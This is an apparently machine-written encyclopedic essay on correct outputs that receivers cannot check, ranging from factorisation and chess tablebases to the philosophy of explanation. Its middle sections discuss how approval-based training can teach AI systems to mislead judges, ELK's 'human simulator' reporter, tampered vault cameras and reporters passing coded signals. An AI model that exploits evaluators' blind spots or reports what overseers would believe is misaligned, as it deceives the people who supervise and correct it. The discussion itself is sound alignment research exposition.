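# Correct outputs that their receivers cannot verify

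## What it means for an output to be correct but unverifiable

An output is correct but unverifiable when it is right but its receiver cannot tell that it is. People often rely on such outputs, as when a patient takes a tablet on a doctor's word or a passenger boards a plane without being able to inspect the wing. The situation has drawn new attention because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs, plans, code and scientific claims that their users may be unable to assess.

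The sender produces the output, and the receiver must decide whether to believe or use it. Either can be a person or a system. The output can be an answer, a proof, a chess move, a forecast or a piece of advice. The sender does not have to be cleverer than the receiver. A junior clerk who has read a long file can give a correct summary to a minister who has not read the file and so cannot check the summary.

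### Four properties

Everyday speech runs together several things that a receiver might want from an output:

- An output is correct if it is true, or meets the standard of the task, whether or not anyone can tell.
- It is checkable if this receiver, with its own time, skill and tools, can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. "Unverifiable" means not checkable by the receiver in question.
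- It is legible if the receiver can follow the reasoning well enough to spot an error in it.
- It counts as understood once the receiver can say why it is correct and can use the reason in new cases.

Correctness does not depend on the receiver, but the other three properties do. To check outputs, a receiver must be able both to accept correct ones and to reject incorrect ones. Someone who accepts everything will accept every correct output without having checked any of them.

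Legibility concerns the reasoning that comes with an output. Some outputs are easy to check even though they come with no reasoning. A legible argument may well be wrong, but its legibility lets the receiver find the mistake.

### A factorisation

Suppose a sender claims that 8051 = 83 × 97. Someone looking for those factors by trying each prime number in turn would fail 22 times, from 2 to 79, before finding that 83 divides exactly. Checking the claim takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = (83 × 100) − (83 × 3) = 8300 − 249 = 8051. The receiver doesn't need to know how the sender found the factors or whether the sender is honest.

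A receiver can check that 83 × 97 = 8051 by multiplying, without understanding the factorisation, and may learn nothing that helps with the next number. Understanding it means seeing that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares is always the product of a sum and a difference, here (90 + 7) × (90 − 7). Someone who has seen this can factorise 9991 almost at once, because it is 100² − 3² and therefore 97 × 103.

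### A chess ending

A chess endgame tablebase is a database that lists, for every arrangement of a few pieces, whether the position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, and usually how far away the win is. A program builds it backwards, starting with every checkmate position. It then adds the positions from which a player can give checkmate in one move, then the positions in which every legal move by the defender leads to a position already on the list. The program repeats these steps until it finds no new positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, a program needs the seven-piece results before it can solve eight-piece endings, according to *Op1*, the chess site Lichess's announcement of a partial eight-piece table.

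The longest forced win found so far in chess takes at least 584 moves. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has worked on endgame tables for about twenty years, found it with eight pieces on the board. According to his note, which a forum member reposted in TalkChess' *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?*, White needs at least that many moves to give mate or reach a won ending with seven pieces, so mate may take longer. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists it with earlier records of 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven, but those count moves to checkmate. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* still gave 584 moves as an example of a record in February 2026. That figure is not a proven maximum. The Lichess table covers about 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, and the site expects no complete set soon.

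The win is correct for chess without the fifty-move rule, which is the standard that record-hunters use. Under that rule, a tournament player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In this line the only two pawns block each other and nobody captures anything, so a defender in a tournament could claim the draw long before the end.

A computer can confirm the result. Bourzutschky obtained it with his own program and then again with a modified version of one by Yakov Konoval, another builder of tablebases. Two programs by different people are unlikely to contain the same slip, although both could rest on the same wrong assumption. There is also a way to test a table without building it again. In the simplest kind, which counts half-moves to mate, write *d*(*p*) for the number stored for position *p*, and let *q* stand for a position one legal move away. The entries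 must satisfy:

- *d*(*p*) = 0 if *p* is checkmate
- *d*(*p*) = 1 + the smallest winning *d*(*q*), if the winning side is to move
- *d*(*p*) = 1 + the largest *d*(*q*), if the losing side is to move, and every *q* must be a win for the other side.

If every position listed as won or lost passes this test, all the claimed wins are real, because each one leads step by step to a checkmate. A separate program can run the test. Haworth, who researches chess endgames at the University of Reading, has noted that the code that verified Konoval's earlier tables was completely independent of the code that generated them.

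A patient beginner could make any one of these comparisons. But the partial table on Lichess holds about 500 trillion positions, and testing one every second would take a person roughly 16 million years. A receiver can therefore check the win only with a suitable computer.

Running the test does not help anyone understand the moves. In the published line, White's king reaches the corner square a1 on move 29, returns there on moves 39, 65, 90 and 108, and stands in the opposite corner on move 283. Strong players can see that each move is legal, and sometimes what it threatens, but they cannot say what White has gained between moves 100 and 200 or apply a lesson from the line to another position. This is also why the bare list of moves is not legible. A reader would not notice if someone replaced one of White's winning moves with a plausible move that no longer wins.

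The 584-move win may have a good explanation that nobody has found. People have worked out some difficult endings by hand. The Russian analyst Troitsky and later the Frenchman Chéron did so for much of the ending of two knights against a pawn, and ChessBase reported that the tables later confirmed much of their work. Or the win may hold only because of how millions of separate variations happen to turn out, in which case no explanation would be much shorter than the table. An output of that kind could be correct and fully checked, but no amount of teaching would enable people to understand it.

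### A forest

A landowner asks which of two tree species to plant on a hillside for timber that her grandchildren will fell in sixty years. The adviser recommends the first, based on the soil, expected rainfall and likely pests. Suppose the advice is correct. The landowner can understand it, and a forestry professor would understand it more fully, but neither can tell now whether the first species will do better than the second. Trial plots and past harvests could expose a bad argument, but they cannot show how these trees will grow in the future climate.

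Waiting may not let the family check the recommendation either. In sixty years they will have one stand of timber and, unless somebody planted a comparison plot at the start, no stand of the other species to compare it with.

### Checkable by whom?

Whether an output can be checked depends on who is checking it, how much time they have, and what tools they can use. One receiver may be able to verify an output that another cannot.

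Skill is the most familiar reason why one receiver can verify an output and another cannot. A patient receives a warning that two of her medicines should not be taken together. She cannot check the warning herself, but a pharmacist with a reference book can do so in minutes.

Whether a receiver can verify an output depends just as much on their tools and time. Suppose the factorisation has two factors of 300 digits each. A laptop can multiply them in far less than a second. To check the same claim by the same rule with pencil and paper, a person would have to do 90,000 single-digit multiplications. At two seconds each, these would take about fifty hours, not counting the additions, and the person would probably make a mistake somewhere.

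A receiver's ability to verify an output can also change over time, even though the output's correctness does not. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move on move 66, a bishop move into the corner. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The first program able to resolve the position appeared in 2012, and anyone with an internet connection can now look up the answer.

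Looking up an answer, however, is different from checking it. A player who consults the table receives another sender's verdict. If the first claim came from that same table, she has received the same verdict twice. A landowner who shows the adviser's report to a second forester is in a better position, because the second opinion may be independent, but she still has not checked the advice herself. Whether it is sensible to rely on such opinions is a separate question from whether she can check the output.

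In most real cases, the receiver can verify part of an output but not all of it. An editor who knows no chemistry can still find an arithmetic error in a chemistry paper, and a driver who can't judge the quality of a repair can still tell that the car now starts. Saying which errors a receiver could catch is therefore usually more accurate than calling an output verifiable or unverifiable.

### Where the gap comes from

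An output may be unverifiable only because it is too long. A committee with one afternoon cannot verify a thousand-page report, even if every statement in it is plain and could be checked individually.

An argument with many steps is also hard to verify, even for a reader with unlimited time. If a reader judges each step correctly 999 times in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging all 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A second reading helps only if it does not repeat the errors of the first.

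Sometimes the receiver cannot verify an output because they lack the concepts to understand it. In *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay on AI and science, Carter argues that AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, and that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". His own example of the diabetes drug metformin suggests that this is too strong. Millions of people have taken metformin over some seventy years, though scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors could use it because a clinical trial can measure whether a drug helps without anyone knowing why. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, which an AI finding might lack. The distinction is fair, but it concerns how much testing a finding has had. Missing concepts matter most where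 no such test exists, because the receiver can then check the finding only by following its reasoning.

In other cases the receiver could judge the output if they had the data. A bank's system flags a customer's payment as fraudulent because it resembles payments from other people's accounts. The customer is not allowed to see those records, so she cannot tell a correct flag from a mistaken one.

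There may be no agreed standard of success. Two competent people who have all the facts can still disagree about which of two school timetables is fairer. Until they agree on what would count as a good answer, correctness itself is unsettled and there is nothing definite to check.

Finally, the results may come too late, as with the forest. This source of the gap is the hardest to remove. More time, better software and expert help can deal with great length and many steps, training can teach some of the missing concepts, and disclosure can supply missing data, but none of these can make an outcome decades away arrive sooner.

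### Why alignment theory cares

The gap matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, because developers use human judgement to train many of these systems. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the system to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The training therefore rewards answers for looking good to the people who judge them.

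When judges can check a system's answers, the answers that look good to them are mostly the correct ones. As systems become more capable than their judges, answers can look good without being correct. A judge who cannot tell a correct proof from a subtly broken one will rate them about equally, so the ratings don't show which is correct. The ratings may still reward confidence, length or a familiar style. The same problem arises after training, when a person has to approve what a system proposes to do. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to keep supervision working in these conditions.

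Human chess players can no longer match the best programs or fully follow their choices, and Carter concludes that people trust the programs because they are unquestionably better. People know they are better because the rules of chess decide who wins, usually within hours, and no human judge has to approve the moves. No such rules decide whether a research plan or a piece of legal advice is good, so training may have to rely mostly on a human judge's opinion.

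## How an unverifiable truth differs from a lie, a mistake and a persuasive falsehood

The sender of an unverifiable truth is sincere and right, but the receiver cannot tell. When people cannot check a statement, they usually worry that the sender is lying or mistaken.

### Five cases

A surveyor inspects a house and tells the buyer that the damp in the back wall comes from a leaking gutter. The buyer, who knows nothing about damp, could hear this in at least five different situations.

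The surveyor may be lying. She may think that water is rising through the foundations but blame the gutter so that the sale goes ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. On this definition, a lie can be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find the man there and arrest him. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. An article in Philosophy Now disagrees, treating falsity as a necessary part of lying, and Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) notes that accounts differ on the point. The traditional definition has the advantage of separating the sender's state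 of mind from the truth of the output.

The surveyor may instead mislead the buyer without lying. She says only that she found a leaking gutter above the damp wall, which is true, and lets him draw the wrong conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

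Or the surveyor may not care what the cause is. She blames the gutter without having looked at it, because a survey seems more professional with a cause in it. Frankfurt calls this bullshit. He discusses a woman who said, after having her tonsils out, that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein rebuked her because she did not know how such a dog feels. The woman wasn't lying, since she did feel bad. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected because her description was "unconnected to a concern with the truth". Such a remark can still be true by luck, and the gutter may really be leaking.

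The surveyor may also be sincere and wrong. Her moisture meter is faulty, and she believes its readings.

Finally, she may be sincere and right. She worked out the cause from moisture readings at different heights and from the pattern of salts on the plaster. She shows the buyer this evidence, but he doesn't know how to interpret it.

| Case | What the sender believes | What the sender wants | Is the output true? |
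|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The statement is false | The receiver to believe it | Usually not, but it can be by accident |
| Misleading truth | The statement is true | The receiver to infer something false | Yes |
| Indifference | Nothing definite either way | Some other effect, such as seeming expert | Only by luck |
| Honest error | The statement is true | To inform the receiver | No |
| Unverifiable truth | The statement is true | To inform the receiver | Yes |

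A lie, a misleading truth, an indifferent remark and an honest error all involve a fault on the sender's side, in her intentions, her care or her instruments. She may not be to blame for a meter that failed, but the defect is still on her side. A buyer who was also a builder might find the fault, but it would still be there. An unverifiable truth has no such fault. The problem is that this particular receiver can't check it. If the surveyor gave the same report to a builder who could check it, no problem would remain.

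A persuasive falsehood can come from a liar, from someone indifferent to the truth, or from an honest person with a bad instrument. It is persuasive because it passes whatever check the receiver applies. A receiver with a poor check may therefore both accept persuasive falsehoods and fail to recognise truths.

These distinctions are harder to apply to an AI system because it is unclear whether it has intentions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define truthfulness and honesty without referring to intentions. They represent a system's beliefs as a model of the world that assigns probabilities to possible facts. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the system's own model, given what the system has observed. A weather-reporting system that relies on a jammed wind gauge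 and reports no wind during a gale is honest but not truthful. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide in a system that is capable enough and has enough information, because its best guesses are then always right.

### What a check is worth

The buyer hears much the same words in all five situations. He can decide whether to believe them only from his impression of the report and a rough idea of how often surveyors are right.

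Suppose that a source is right 95% of the time. Let *t* be the rate at which the receiver accepts correct outputs, and *f* the rate at which he accepts incorrect ones. The probability that an accepted output is correct is then

0.95*t* / (0.95*t* + 0.05*f*).

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct and 50 are not.

| Receiver | *t* | *f* | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are correct | Rejected outputs that are correct |
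|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.9 | 0.1 | 855 | 5 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 95% |
| Misled | 0.4 | 0.8 | 380 | 40 | 90.5% | 98.3% |

The skilled receiver gains a lot from checking. The guessing receiver learns nothing, as does any receiver for whom *t* equals *f*, however high or low both are. The misled receiver does worse than if he had not checked. He faces opaque truths and polished errors, so the outputs he rejects are more likely to be correct than the ones he accepts.

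Before any check, the odds that an output is correct are 19 to 1. Acceptance multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, which is 9 for the skilled receiver and one half for the misled one.

The misled receiver would do better to accept everything. To find that out, he would have to know *t* and *f*, which he can measure only on outputs whose correctness someone has established in another way. Without such outputs, he can observe only that he accepts 420 in every 1,000. Of those he accepts, 90.5% are correct. A receiver who accepts 42% of outputs at random would have the same acceptance rate, but 95% of the outputs he accepts would be correct. A receiver who catches every error but accepts only about 44% of correct outputs would also have that rate, and all the outputs he accepts would be correct. None of the three can tell from the acceptance rate which receiver he is.

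*f* also depends on the source of the errors. A faulty meter sometimes gives absurd readings that even an amateur may notice, so *f* may be fairly low. A liar who knows how the receiver checks will choose falsehoods that pass, and *f* can approach 1. A receiver who accepts 90% of correct outputs would then be right about 94.5% of what he accepts, slightly less than if he had not checked.

### When approval is the reward

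The same arithmetic applies when developers train a system by rewarding it for the approval of human judges. If a share *q* of the system's outputs is correct, judges approve of a share

*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f* = *f* + *q*(*t* − *f*).

Skilled judges approve correct outputs more often than wrong ones (*t* is greater than *f*), so a system gets more approval as it becomes more accurate. If the judges are misled, it gets less approval as its accuracy rises. At the misled receiver's rates, a system that is right 95% of the time gets approval for 42% of its outputs, compared with 60% for one that is right half the time and 80% for one that is always wrong.

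Few judges are misled about everything, so *t* is more plausibly well above *f* on easy questions and below it on some kinds of hard ones. Training could then make a system more accurate on questions judges can check and less accurate on those they can't, while total approval keeps rising. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which training on human feedback raised approval substantially but barely raised correctness.

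Unverifiability differs from deception but can lead to it, even if nobody in this process intends to deceive. The developers want correct answers, and the judges approve what seems right to them. But errors that look right get more reward than truths that look wrong, so a system that can predict what judges will believe can get more reward by giving them that answer. If the system's own model of the world makes another answer more probable, its output is dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition.

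A well-meaning person can be tempted in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who knows that a listener distrusts him, and so says something he believes is false to get the listener to believe something true. This isn't a lie under the traditional definition, because the speaker doesn't want the listener to believe the statement. It is still a bad habit for an adviser, because the listener can no longer take his words at face value.

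### Inaccessible information

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "inaccessible information" for information that a system may have learned but that developers have no straightforward way to train it to report. He calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a system trained on things people can check also reports it correctly. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because anyone can wait and listen, but her thoughts may be inaccessible even if a system predicts her words well partly by tracking those thoughts.

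*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Researchers train a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions for many days ahead. They can check each prediction by looking at the sky. But the network outputs only positions. If it has learned something equivalent to the law of gravity, the researchers have no comparable way to extract that knowledge or to recognise it if they did.

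The sender of an ordinary unverifiable truth has given the correct answer, but the receiver cannot check it. With inaccessible information, the system may not give the correct answer, because developers who cannot check its answers have no reliable way to train it to give correct ones.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, turned this difficulty into a research problem, usually known as ELK. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond.

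An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its core component is a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the diamond seems safe. A second program learns to predict their judgements, and the system then searches for actions that should lead to footage in which the diamond seems safe to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

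Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. The predictor must in some sense contain the information that something is wrong, because it could not otherwise have predicted what a tampered camera would show. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every camera, and owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

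They would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still there. To do this, they add a reporter, a component that can access the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers could train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in cases too hard for people to judge.

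Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which category they fall under. The human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

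Training on human labels gives the direct translator no advantage over the human simulator. Suppose that people label 1,000 easy cases correctly. Both reporters match all 1,000 labels. If people instead mislabel 10 cases in a way that a good model of human judgement would predict, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. Better labels can remove the human simulator's advantage but do not put it at a disadvantage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a system in this position might as well flip a coin. The comparison illustrates the risk but does not mean that the two outcomes are equally likely. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter the training would find.

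The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human one. Coordinates are easy to translate into "inside the vault". But if a predictor's categories had no close human counterparts, even what counts as a correct translation would be unclear.

### Testing on questions with known answers

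Developers can at least test a system's honesty on questions they can check. Similarly, if everything a court can confirm in a witness's testimony turns out to be true, the court gives more weight to the rest.

Such tests can expose careless systems, faulty instruments and clumsy lies. But a direct translator and a human simulator both pass, because they give the same answers wherever people can work out the truth. The developers are in the same position as the guessing receiver. Truth and error pass at equal rates, so a pass does not change the odds of either.

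Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to label code as correct or faulty from the labels of a human engineer who never makes a mistake on the training examples. The system may learn to predict which code is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions would differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to detect, and the engineer cannot label such code reliably.

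The developers could test the reporter with secret information, for example by filming the vault with an extra camera that it knows nothing about. This would catch a reporter that gives the answers people would believe if they had seen only the ordinary footage. But if the developers use the results for training, the reporter may learn to imitate people who have seen the extra footage too. It would then be wrong only about tampering that fools both cameras, which is an improvement but doesn't solve the problem.

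Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable at earning the training reward will reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of being honest. This follows fairly directly from how they define capability, since a system that corrected the evaluator would lose reward. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator, provided the training method does not favour any of the systems that are equally capable in training.

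The second result is weaker than the word "impossibility" in their title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely, and it does not cover training that favours honest systems for some other reason. Some training may do so. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of its errors, though not all. Whether this favours honesty depends on whether it is simpler to learn to translate the system's own knowledge or to predict what people will think, and that may vary between systems.

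### What researchers have tried

After publishing the problem, the Alignment Research Center ran a two-month contest for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples listed so far. The organisers then described new counterexamples to the main kinds of winning proposal.

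Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two situations produce the same footage but the diamond is missing in one of them, a direct translator gives different answers and a human simulator does not. However, a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a random number to pick any story that fits the footage, so its answers would vary without depending on the truth.

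Another proposal was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a screen showing a film of the diamond rises in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny internal change that represents a large change in the world, so truthful answers would also change abruptly.

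A larger group of entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true information is useful. The two systems might instead develop a code in which the reporter conveys information through its choice of answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

The organisers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable counterexample was enough to rule out a proposal, even if it might work on real systems. The original report still expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Friedl and colleagues treated the problem as open in 2026 and offered no solution of their own.

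Other researchers look for knowledge inside the system instead of relying on its answers. This avoids rewarding the system for answers that please people. Harris and colleagues describe earlier studies in which signals within a language model helped predict whether a statement was true, even when the text was misleading. Friedl and colleagues place *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) among the methods for predicting a model's beliefs in this way. But researchers can confirm that a signal tracks truth only on statements they can check, so the same doubt remains about whether it does so on the rest.

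Harris and colleagues' method labels each training example with a description of its evaluator's reliability. After training, the developers tell the system that its evaluator is very reliable and hope that it responds with the truth. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while endorsing one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the simulated evaluator could be swayed. The model trained without labels endorsed 47.9% of wrong answers. The model trained with labels endorsed 21.6% when told that the evaluator could not be swayed at all. Shuffled labels gave no improvement, so the improvement depended on the labels' content. The method failed in three of nine runs.

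This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than the one in the vault. The researchers knew exactly how easily each evaluator could be swayed, and some training examples rewarded the truth more than agreement, so the model could learn from the contrast. If the rewards for agreement were evenly spread, they also averaged 1, which would have given the unlabelled model almost no incentive to favour the truth. Nobody can supply training examples that reward truthful reports of undetectable tampering, and nobody knows how easily a judge is fooled on a question whose answer no one can check.

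## Why an explanation can be adequate for one audience and not for another

A receiver who cannot check an answer may be able to check it once the sender has explained it. But an explanation that helps one receiver can fail to help another, and philosophers disagree about why. Some think that an explanation is good or bad in itself and that only the way to teach it depends on the audience. Others think that something counts as an explanation only as an answer to somebody's question.

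The old theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational is simple enough to illustrate the whole dispute. It means that no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2. Some come close. For example, 7/5 gives 49/25, just under 2, and 17/12 gives 289/144, just over.

### One theorem and three audiences

A student who knows some algebra can follow the usual proof that √2 is irrational. The proof begins by assuming that √2 = *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and the fraction is in lowest terms.

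- Squaring both sides gives *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even.
- An odd number times itself is odd, so *a* must be even. Write *a* = 2*c*.
- Then 4*c*² = 2*b*², so *b*² = 2*c*², and *b* is even as well.
- If *a* and *b* are both even, the fraction was not in its lowest terms. So there is no such fraction.

A number theorist needs only one sentence. The prime 2 occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of *a*² and an odd number of times in that of 2*b*², so the two cannot be equal. This argument relies on every whole number having only one prime factorisation, which the sender need not mention to her. She can also see from the argument that the square root of any whole number is irrational unless that number is a perfect square.

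A nine-year-old doesn't know algebra and may never have seen a square root, so the sender can start with floor tiles and ask whether the tiles in a square can ever form two smaller squares of equal size, with none left over. A square of 49 tiles is one tile short of forming two squares of 25. A square of 289 forms two squares of 144 with one tile left over.

Suppose somebody claims to have the smallest square of tiles that can be rearranged into two equal squares. Two such small squares, placed in opposite corners of the big one, overlap in the middle and leave two equal corners bare. Since the small squares have exactly enough tiles to cover the big one, the extra tiles in the overlap must exactly fill the two bare corners. But then the middle square can also be rearranged into two equal squares, and it is smaller than the supposed smallest. Mathematicians usually credit this argument to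 Stanley Tennenbaum.

| Step | Child | Student | Number theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim means | Add it, using tiles | One sentence | Drop it |
| Why failing to find a fraction proves nothing | Add it, with the near misses | A reminder | Drop it |
| If *a*² is even, so is *a* | The tiles avoid it | Prove it | Drop it |
| Each number has one prime factorisation | The tiles avoid it | The proof avoids it | Rely on it silently |
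| Which other roots are irrational | Leave it for later | Set it as an exercise | Include it |

The child also needs to be told how the tiles relate to fractions, which the others can work out for themselves. If the square of *a*/*b* were 2, a square with *a* tiles along each side would have exactly as many tiles as two squares with *b* tiles along each side. Without this explanation, she can't apply what she has learned about tiles to fractions.

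### Explanation as an argument

In Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), to explain something is to answer the question "why?" and not only the question "what?". Hempel went on to develop the account that later philosophers of science treated as the standard one. In its basic form an explanation is an argument that meets four conditions:

- Its conclusion describes the thing to be explained.
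- The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
- At least one premise is a law of nature, and the argument would fail without it.
- All the premises are true.

Salmon's *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a participant's history of the debate, gives Hempel's example of a Bunsen flame that turns yellow. The flame turned yellow because someone put rock salt in it, rock salt is a sodium compound, and all sodium compounds turn Bunsen flames yellow. Anyone who knew these facts should have expected the yellow flame.

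None of the four conditions mentions a listener. According to Hu (2021), Hempel thought that a good explanation, like a good proof, does not depend on what particular people believe or can follow. The tile argument is valid even if the child stops following it halfway through. But Hempel also held that explanation aims at understanding, and Hu argues that the two views are consistent.

Hempel knew that people leave out what their listeners already know, but he did not think this affected what an explanation is. He accepted that his models excluded a traveller's wordless gestures to a mechanic about a broken car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* likewise points out that such models were only meant to cover explanations of why things happen, not of how to bake a pie or what a word means.

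A flagpole illustrates a problem with the account. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but this does not seem to explain why the pole is that tall. Both deductions meet all four of the account's conditions, so the conditions do not capture the difference between them.

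### Explanation as an answer

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger approached explanation through the questions people ask. "Why is it the case that *P*?" presupposes *P*. If someone asks why a conductor warped during a short circuit, but it had warped long before, the right response is to correct the question.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen took up a criticism of this approach, that the same words can express several different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the third question but not the second. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives in each question its contrast class.

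The questioner also wants a particular kind of reason. A father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This answer is cheeky if the father wanted to know whether visitors were coming. If they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is the answer he needs.

A why-question has three parts: a topic *P*, a contrast class *X* that includes *P*, and a relevance relation *R*, which determines what kind of reason counts. A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Someone who gives this answer claims that *P* and *A* are true, that the other members of *X* are false, and that *A* is relevant in the way *R* requires.

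Van Fraassen argues that explanation is a "three-term relation, between theory, fact, and context". He uses N. R. Hanson's example of a road death, which a doctor attributes to bleeding, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. The planner takes the brakes as given and asks what else could have prevented the death, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given. Both can be right, but combining their answers would not produce the one true cause. In van Fraassen's view, an all-knowing being with no particular interests would have all the information needed for any explanation but would have no explanations.

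The same ambiguity affects the square root of 2. Someone who asks why it is irrational may want to know how we can rule out every fraction, including those with larger numbers than anyone has tried. The tile argument answers that. Someone else may want to know why √2 is irrational when √4 is not. She needs to see where the proof fails if 4 replaces 2. From *a*² = 4*b*² it still follows that *a* is even, but writing *a* = 2*c* now gives only *c*² = *b*², which does not force *b* to be even. The tile argument is correct, but it would not answer her question.

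Van Fraassen thinks that context also settles the problem of the flagpole. In his short story, a man builds a tower tall enough for its shadow to cover, every evening, the terrace where he first declared his love to a maid. Van Fraassen suggests that in this context the shadow does explain the tower's height. Salmon objects that the owner's wish for such a shadow explains the height, since the wish came before the tower and the shadow came after. Salmon's account seems better because it keeps causes before their effects and still fits every detail of the story, so the example does not show that a change of context can reverse the direction of an explanation.

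Van Fraassen also claims that answering the questions people care about is a reason to use a theory, but no extra reason to think it true. This claim may matter more to receivers who cannot check what they hear, because a satisfying explanation is only as well supported as the information it contains.

### Explanation as an act

Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), begins with what people do when they explain something. A doctor accounts for John's headache by saying that he drank too much last night. John's wife may use the same words to criticise him, and then she isn't explaining anything. As Salmon sets out the theory, a speaker who explains something by uttering certain words must meet two conditions:

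1. The speaker intends the words to make the thing understandable.
2. The speaker believes that the words express a correct answer to the question at issue.

An audience understands something if there is a sufficiently complete answer that it knows is correct. For instance, understanding why Nero fiddled means knowing that "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is a correct answer.

Achinstein then separates correct explanations from good ones. A correct explanation may be too hard for its listeners or of no interest to them. To judge whether it is good, he asks what instructions the speaker should be following, such as to cite a law, to name a cause or to describe the microscopic structure. Instructions are appropriate for an audience if:

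- the audience does not already understand the matter in the way they call for
- some answer that follows them would enable the audience to understand it in that way
- the audience is interested in understanding it in that way
- such an understanding would be valuable to the audience.

It is also enough if the speaker can reasonably believe that all four conditions hold. Achinstein argues from the history of science that no single set of instructions suits every scientific audience.

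"Use prime factorisation" fails the second condition for the child, who could not follow the result. It usually fails the first for the number theorist, who has understood √2 that way for years. To tell her something new, the sender might have to explain which property of the whole numbers the proof depends on and in which other number systems the proof would fail.

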